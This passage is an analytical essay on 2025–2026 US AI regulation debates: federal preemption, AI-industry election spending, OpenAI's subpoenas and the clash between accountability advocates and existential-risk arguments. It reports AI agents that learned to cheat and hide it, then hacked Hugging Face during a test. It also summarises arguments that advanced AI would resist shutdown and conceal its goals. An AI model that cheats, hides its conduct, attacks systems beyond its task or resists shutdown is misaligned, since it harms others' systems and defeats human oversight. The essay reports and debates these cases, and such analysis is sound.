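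The argument about China is that a lead in AI brings military and economic power, and that Chinese companies will not slow down because American ones do. Since the best Chinese models have followed American ones within months, even a short delay could matter. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a moderate version of this argument in May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports her fear that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a time critical to American competitiveness.

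China regulates AI as well. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and put them through a security assessment, though censorship is a large part of the purpose. The industry's own conduct is a bigger problem for the China argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months until the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Advanced chips would presumably help Chinese developers far more than a state law that makes American developers publish a safety plan. This doesn't refute techno-optimists who also oppose the chip sales, but it suggests that the China argument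 is used more against regulation than against exports.

### A shared enemy and two burdens of proof

Both sides distrust rules that incumbents write. Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies, and AI Now would probably agree on these. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Critics in the accountability movement had asked the same question about Altman's licensing proposal.

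Techno-optimists want few rules so that newcomers can challenge the leaders, but the movement expects few rules to favour the leaders and wants rules aimed at size and control. Commercial interests also limit the techno-optimists' dislike of incumbents, since Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

The two sides disagree most clearly about who should have to prove that a technology is safe or harmful. Andreessen calls the precautionary principle an enemy, because he thinks that requiring people to show that something new is safe before introducing it would have prevented almost all progress since fire. AI Now argued in a 2023 report that companies should have to show that their systems do no harm. Neither rule suits every product, since few people want safety trials for a spelling checker or want drugs sold without them. The choice matters a great deal to the supermarket applicant, because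 if she has to prove that the software treated her unfairly, she needs data that only the chain and its vendor have.

The other disagreement is about who counts as harmed. Techno-optimists add up benefits and harms over everyone, including future patients. Accountability advocates give priority to identifiable people whom a system has already hurt, especially those with little power. Each side has a fair complaint. The movement's writers seldom mention patients who die waiting for a treatment, and techno-optimists often cite those patients to defend products unrelated to medicine, such as tenant screening.

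### Preemption in 2025

The industry's most important demand in Washington is preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress has passed no general law on AI, while the states have passed many, so overriding state laws would remove most of the rules written specifically for AI.

Preemption can take several forms, with different effects on state law. The Utah bill, for example, would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. A federal law that allowed 30 days would void Utah's deadline if it were a *ceiling*, but not if it were a *floor*, because Utah's deadline is stricter. Under *conflict preemption*, the ordinary doctrine, Utah's deadline would probably also stand, because a company that reports within 15 days obeys both laws. A *moratorium* would block Utah's law without setting a federal deadline.

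House Republicans first tried a moratorium, adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill in May 2025. Vance defended federal preemption as a way to stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. The ban had opponents in both parties. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025) was adapted from an open letter that state legislators had signed, and the ACLU counts seventeen Republican governors among the opponents. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort to remove the ban, and the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called the result a choice of "fragmentation over coherence".

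In November House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, reports that President Trump backed the idea on social media the day after the news broke. This attempt failed too.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to fight state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous", and states with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to find grounds in federal law for overriding those laws.

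A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The president can only send lawyers to court, withhold money and ask agencies to interpret their powers broadly. The agencies were slow. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), by June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published its list, so the FCC was still waiting, and the FTC had missed its deadline. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

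Pressure may work without a court ruling, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits only partly explain the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump signed his order.

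Something similar happened in Utah. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

### Preemption in 2026

The White House and members of Congress made at least six more proposals in 2026, which differ considerably in how they would affect state law.

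| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for one "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
| March | Blackburn's draft | Overrides only laws that conflict with it | Draft |
| June | Great American AI Act | Blocks laws on developing models for three years | Split into separate bills |
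| July | FRONTIER Act | Bars new duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
| September | Senate negotiators' draft | Overrides state AI laws | Draft |
| November | Revised FRONTIER Act | Overrides only weaker state laws | Summary published, full text not released |

Blackburn had opposed the moratorium, and her own draft follows the ordinary doctrine of preemption. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that the draft would override a state law only to the extent that the two conflict, and would require audits of high-risk systems for political bias.

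Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered more of a bargain in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. For three years, it would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and admit licensed independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the plans would have to cover risks such as a cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These duties would expire along with the freeze on state regulation, unless Congress renewed them.

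Unlike a plain moratorium, this proposal would have created the first comprehensive federal regime for AI. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two software trade groups supported it, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation criticised the preemption. In a letter that Check My Ads published, AI Now and many other groups said they did not oppose a national approach, and asked Congress for a strong federal floor on which states could build. The case of the supermarket applicant illustrates their objection to the bargain, since the federal duties concern mass casualties and would not help her.

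The draft would not have taken away all her protection either, because it kept state rules on the use of AI and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The ACLU nevertheless warned that states might lose privacy and antidiscrimination rules for developers, and 203 state legislators from 42 states predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court. Much would have depended on how judges distinguished developing a model from using it. A vendor that retrains a rented model on a supermarket's hiring records arguably does both.

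The industry's case for a single set of rules is reasonable in principle. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he pointed out that some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He added that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

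The numbers behind the case are weaker. CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) says the few regulatory laws among those enacted are deliberately harmonised, so the patchwork "has not materialized". Demand Progress is campaigning against preemption, and Schruers's example suggests that its claim is a little too strong.

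The argument about small businesses also fits the House bills badly. Small companies mostly use AI, and the bills leave state rules about use in place. The rules the bills would override include safety laws for the largest developers. There is at least one exception, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

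Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills and put the safety provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A Senate draft reported in September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government stop them from releasing a dangerous model (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By then, supporters of preemption were offering considerably more regulation in return for it than they had in 2025.

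The midterm elections in November improved the movement's position. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that changes the federal standard from a ceiling on state regulation to a floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trump can still veto whatever passes. A floor also leaves open whether a state law counts as "more protective" if it requires faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits.

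Congress had another AI dispute that month besides preemption. On 13 November the AI Now Institute issued a statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had voted 73 to 25 to advance four days earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill that changes federal permitting and directs the federal energy regulator to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Those provisions affect how companies build AI infrastructure, not whether a state may regulate a model or a hiring tool.

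### Money in elections

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the main backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates of either party who favour a light national framework over state rules, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025.

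Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI developers. When Bores ran for an open seat in Congress in Manhattan, the group's network spent millions of dollars against him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

The result alone does not show whether AI money caused his defeat. He faced a crowded field, and candidates in such fields usually lose. The campaign against him also brought him publicity, and a rival committee backed by AI money paid for advertisements supporting him. Estimating the effect would require polls from before and after the advertising, or a similar race without any. Even if the attacks caused his defeat, that would be weak evidence of voters' views on regulation, because prominent advertisements attacked his former job at the data company Palantir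 and its work for immigration authorities. In Utah's primary on the same day, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, defeated a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

The wider record is just as hard to interpret. Leopold cites a *Washington Post* count in which 19 of 20 candidates with AI-industry support won or reached a run-off in early primaries in Texas and North Carolina. But committees that want influence tend to back likely winners, so one would expect a high success rate even if the money changed no votes. The money may have more effect on politicians who never become targets. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor a bill, and that decision would not show up in election results.

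AI companies fund both sides of the dispute over regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs in both parties. Totals for "AI money" therefore mix opposing campaigns and do not measure spending against regulation alone. Leopold quotes two such totals, the *Post*'s figure of more than $185 million that AI companies and their allies had committed by March 2026 and a *New York Times* count of at least $83 million in federal donations during 2025.

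Anthropic's money puts the accountability movement in an awkward position because it helps candidates who want rules but comes from a company those rules would govern. The techno-optimist David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

### Subpoenas and a voluntary accord

In 2025 OpenAI put more direct pressure on some of its critics. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small advocacy group called Encode, while Calvin was having dinner. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former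 OpenAI employees.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were funding its critics. That is a fair reason to ask Encode about its donors, but a poor one to ask about a California safety bill, which Calvin said the demand also covered. It also applies less well to groups that had filed nothing in the case. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on what it calls mission alignment, said publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

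Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas were a much heavier burden on the groups that received them than on the company. A company of its size can easily afford to issue them, while a group with a handful of employees may spend weeks responding. Groups like Encode act as a forum in Bovens's sense, though a weak one, and the subpoenas made them answer to the company they were questioning.

By the autumn of 2026 several AI companies were publicly asking for some government oversight, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. At federal level this led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord leaves room for later regulation but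 relies mostly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, an approach Trump has called "self-policing".

Techno-optimists can defend the Accord as quick and flexible, and audits under it may well find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. But unlike accountability as Bovens defines it, the Accord has no body that can impose consequences on a company that breaks its word.

Voluntary promises can occasionally become legally enforceable. The FTC has long treated a company's broken public promise, for instance about privacy, as a deceptive practice, and in principle it could do the same with a promise about safety audits. But the FTC chooses which cases to pursue, and the president, who prefers self-policing, appoints its commissioners.

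## The dispute with the existential-risk view

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who signed the Accord for OpenAI and Anthropic, had also signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people in the accountability movement think such warnings do harm. They give four reasons, often without separating them: the warnings distract from harms that are already happening, rely on falsely precise probabilities, shift blame from companies to software, and benefit the companies that issue them. These claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

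All four could be true even if the danger is real. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the case for the danger in three steps. First, it is possible to build a machine that far surpasses people in the abilities needed to gain control of the world. Second, people may do so fairly soon. Third, unless they get the machine's goals right, it may put its own goals ahead of human welfare. Häggström adds that almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to stop people from switching it off, to gather resources, and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. He grants that nobody has proved the last step.

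Häggström complains that AI ethicists, his name for researchers on bias and other present harms, seldom say which step in the argument for existential risk is wrong. Meredith Whittaker, the co-founder of AI Now, called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", which dismisses the argument without rebutting it. The complaint is fair, but Häggström then speculates about the psychology of people who disagree with him, though he dislikes arguments from motive when critics use them against his own side. He suggests, for instance, that they see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle with one that would kill everybody alike.

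### Distraction from present harm

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risks, published a letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on language models that Google had wanted her to withdraw, published a reply through DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said its signatories had ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most, for making hypothetical risks look more important than actual ones.

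AlgorithmWatch makes the argument more cautiously. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other. They argue that this fails in practice because longtermists treat extinction as categorically more important, so present harms can never take priority.

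Whether attention to one danger crowds out the other is an empirical question, and Häggström points out that the answer depends on whether the supply of attention is fixed. If it is, every article about extinction takes the place of one about biased software. If warnings about extinction make more people care about AI's effects, some of the new attention may spill over to present harms. He cites an early study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after the warnings, though the popularity of ChatGPT may have caused much of this. Häggström also observes that it is nearly always the ethicists who ask the other side to be quiet, but people who already have the public's attention have little reason to ask that of their rivals.

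The best evidence so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, each through five news headlines with opening lines. A fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

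Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines, rather than nothing, changed ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the study's many hypotheses. Researchers conventionally treat an effect as significant if this value is below 0.05.

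| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

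Only one of the seven results, the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, points towards distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The extinction headlines worked as intended, raising people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

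Some defenders of the existential-risk view regard the matter as closed. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, one of them writes that Hoes checked the claim about distraction and it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. Her participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The ratings also let participants express concern about every risk at once, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with a few weeks left in its session has to prioritize.

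Nobody has run a comparable test on funding or legislative time. The bargain in the Great American AI Act, in which concern about catastrophe helped to win the freeze on state rules, shows how distraction could happen in Congress without any change in public opinion. To find out whether this is typical, researchers could code several years of hearings and bills by subject and check whether those on hiring, housing and benefits became rarer as those on catastrophe became more common.

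Warnings about extinction may also be poor at holding attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They find that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction might gain support by talking about the accountability movement's issues.

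### Tiny probabilities and large numbers

At a 2023 event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled a conversation from more than ten years earlier. An acquaintance had told her that because so many people would live in the future, even a minuscule chance of a superintelligent machine wanting to wipe out humanity made preventing it the most important thing anyone could do. She thought this was ridiculous, though the conclusion does follow if one accepts the premises.

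Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 100,000 lives. The second will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second programme saves 8 billion × 0.000001 = 8,000 lives on average, and the foundation should pay for the first.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people, or ten thousand trillion, could still live if Earth stays habitable for another billion years. If future people count too, the second programme saves 10^16 × 0.000001 = 10 billion lives on average. That is more than the number of people alive, so no programme that helps only living people could save as many. Even if the second programme lowered the risk by only one in a hundred billion, it would save as many lives as the first.

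One can avoid this result by refusing to add up lives in this way. Loi and colleagues think that basic rights are not quantities that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh, and that the mathematics seems neutral but favours utilitarian ethics. A foundation that agrees with them would not deny help to a wrongly accused benefit claimant because of a calculation about lives in the year 900,000,000. It would still need a way to divide its budget, since rights don't determine how much to spend on each danger.

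Another way is to question the number of future people. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that saving humanity from one danger is worth much less if other dangers will probably destroy it soon afterwards. Bostrom's figure amounts to 10 million new people a year for a billion years. If humanity also has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of dying out from other causes, it can expect to last about a thousand years, which makes 10 billion future people. The second programme then saves 10,000 of them and 8,000 people alive today, far fewer than the first programme saves. Longtermists reply that the risk may fall sharply once humanity has survived the next century or two, which would restore most of Bostrom's figure.

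The foundation should also ask how anyone knows that the second programme lowers the risk. If it is just as likely to raise the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people will live in the future. This worry is practical because OpenAI's founders meant to make AI safe but, by Karen Hao's account, set off the race.

Many defenders of the existential-risk view would say that this misses their point, because they don't believe the probability is tiny. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes this reply in *Big bang, low bar*. Even without counting future people, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A programme that lowered the chance from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would save 800,000 people on average, eight times as many as the foundation's first programme. Häggström still believes in the longtermist argument but has become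 less keen to use it in public, because it seems needlessly roundabout when the people at risk include the listener's own family.

The dispute is ultimately about whether figures like 1 percent mean anything. Loi and colleagues distinguish between probabilities based on repeated trials, such as coin flips, and those based on asking experts about something that has never happened. Estimates of AI risk are of the second kind. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at over 10 percent. The industry newsletter Big Technology calls such numbers guesses that only look mathematical because they are given as percentages.

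Price answers that people who manage risks often have nothing better than rough estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was good enough to act on. But the engineers had two dozen earlier flights and some damaged seals to learn from. AI experts have no superintelligent machine to study, and Price accepts that they are further from the danger they warn about than the engineers were.

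The charge of false precision is therefore a good objection to some uses of these numbers, such as ranking extinction above hunger or police violence on the basis of a survey. It doesn't justify ignoring the danger, because someone who calls a probability unknowable cannot also know that it is negligible. Price thinks the worse the possible outcome, the less evidence we should need before looking into it, and looking into it requires little compared with what some longtermists ask for.

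Loi and colleagues also suspect longtermists of favouring disasters that are easy to model, though they admit that showing this bias would require empirical research. They argue that human-rights violations could erode democracy, and that a divided world might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Unlike their other arguments, this one accepts the longtermists' aim and disputes only how to pursue it.

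### Blaming the software

The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development warned of "powerful digital minds". Gebru and her co-authors replied that such language misattributes agency, and that the builders of an artefact are accountable, not the artefact itself. The language repeats, on a much larger scale, the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. If the public believes that a mind has escaped, people will ask what it wanted and may forget to ask who was responsible for letting it escape.

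This became a concrete dispute in July 2026. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", a phrase that mentions neither the agents nor OpenAI.

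People who fear extinction from AI saw the agents' attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it. They did so while pursuing the test's goal. Big Technology describes the episode as a glimpse of how a smarter system might treat people as obstacles, but stresses that this remains speculation.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal gives the evidence for blaming negligence. The agents had learned to cheat because OpenAI's training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured test environment and deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. Each was a decision by people whom a court or regulator could question. The essay comes from writers who have spent much of their careers defending technology against predictions of environmental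 doom, so people outside the accountability movement also hold this view.

The two readings are compatible. A system that learns to cheat and hide it because its training rewarded this is very close to what Häggström and others fear, whether or not it has anything like a will. And if a leading company made such basic mistakes with agents it knew could hack, that is a reason to expect worse mistakes with more capable ones. But the readings predict different things. If negligence is the whole explanation, competent security and intact safeguards should prevent such attacks. Repeated breakouts from well-secured environments would show that it isn't, and that rules about ordinary diligence won't be enough.

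Neither reading excuses OpenAI, just as a dog's independence doesn't excuse its owner. If anything, a company that says it can't reliably control its product has given a reason for stricter liability. As critics argue, people often talk about extinction in a way that shifts blame away from companies, but the belief that AI may escape control doesn't imply that companies are less responsible.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

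Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If advanced AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if everyone dies, profits no longer matter. Worrying about extinction therefore costs the company nothing this year, unlike a lawsuit over a discriminatory hiring tool. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which claimed that the spectre of an all-powerful machine helps tech firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that, despite the grand language around AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft defined it in commercial terms, as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

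The claim that the warnings are marketing fits the events of 2026 poorly. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", as Prospect reports. Politicians responded with calls for hearings and for pauses on data centres. Big Technology points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed fast growth to justify their valuations, so the warnings threatened them at a bad moment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

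Speaking out may well benefit the employee through podcast appearances and book deals. Big Technology adds that this doesn't invalidate the warning. Motives still matter to some extent, because so much of the evidence is insiders' opinion. If Coxon had produced a reproducible experiment, his reasons for publishing it would hardly matter. Since he offered his judgement, the public has to ask how good it is and what might have biased it. *Prospect* criticises journalists because so few of them asked, and because they assumed the people who make a technology must know best about its dangers.

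In a more defensible version of the fourth argument, the warnings can help the companies without anyone intending it. They make AI seem powerful enough to be worth any investment, and a few laboratories seem like the only ones that understand it. The companies lose if governments respond with a binding limit on training, but they probably gain if governments invite them to write the rules.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, go further in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope technology will transform human beings and, in some versions, take them into space. Rationalism aims to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*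 summarises the paper's claim that the drive to build AGI goes back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability. Torres told the Truthdig audience that "doomers" and accelerationists imagine much the same future of digital, immortal, space-faring people, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

This explains why people who say AI may end the world start companies to build it, which puzzles many outsiders. Häggström says he used to find it absurd to put safety advocates and accelerationists in one camp. He now sees some support for that grouping in the conduct of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and raced ahead anyway.

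But the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Häggström's three steps would be no weaker if every AI safety researcher had read eugenicists. Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of misusing a quotation in which Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, said that superintelligence was a more serious threat than bias. They cut his statement that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It groups people who want to slow AI down with people who want to speed it up, which is a serious drawback in a dispute over regulation.

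The paper's better argument, which does not depend on eugenics, is about testing. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, says that engineers can test a system built for a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI for safety. This is a problem for any regulator who wants proof that a general-purpose model is safe. Developers can test for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, but finding no problem with ten of them is little evidence about an eleventh.

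### Two letters in one week

In late July 2026 two industry groups published letters that seemed to ask for opposite things. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July, had 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz (Indian Express, *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*). The signatories warned the government against "premature restrictions" on models that anyone can download. They also argued that such models keep the benefits of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", an argument the accountability movement would recognise.

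*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signatories were employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Fortune (2026) reports. A copy of the list saved by a GitHub user on launch day had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories feared that AI would soon do most of the research on better AI, and that nobody would be able to keep up. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing this down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

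For people who fear extinction, this was an important step. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi calls the employees' letter the most important open letter in years and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Critics in the accountability movement were less impressed. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the two letters complement each other, since one would spread AI through the whole economy and the other would make a few companies indispensable in defining its dangers. It says neither group of signatories asked who should own AI or whether the public may refuse it.

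OpenAI's behaviour supports this reading. It endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* and later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation', Nvidia says*, signed the other letter too. A company can sign both because neither commits it to anything. However, the letters also show that not every company in "the industry" has an interest in frightening the public. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so fear of AI threatens its business. Companies that sell access to closed models might gain if fear led governments to restrict downloadable ones. The claim that extinction talk serves the companies is therefore more plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Nvidia or Meta.

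The Hugging Face attack also gave supporters of open weights a practical argument. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed Anthropic model, which refused because its safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then contained the attack with a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Truthout, by contrast, argues that once people have copied such a model, nobody can recall it or guarantee that its safeguards stay in place.

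### Sincere but mistaken

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that warnings of extinction from AI are sincere but wrong, and bad for safety. They object that commentators present only two options, that the danger is real and imminent or that the people who warn of it are lying. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, but they don't expect it to become an independent power.

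Narayanan and Kapoor concede more to the other side than most critics do. They agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019 an international panel estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments did not spend it. They also think Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the internet deserves study. Because they see AI as amplifying existing risks, they want to make society more resilient to attacks of every kind. Aligning the models' goals with human values would not protect a hospital whose computers are easy to hack.

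Their evidence on public attention partly supports the claim about distraction. In their view, the agents' actual attacks over the summer got far less coverage than Coxon's resignation and the predictions that followed. They say this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, while extinction is a visceral subject, not because of any conspiracy. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computers as the country's most important problem, so the coverage may not have displaced much concern about present harms.

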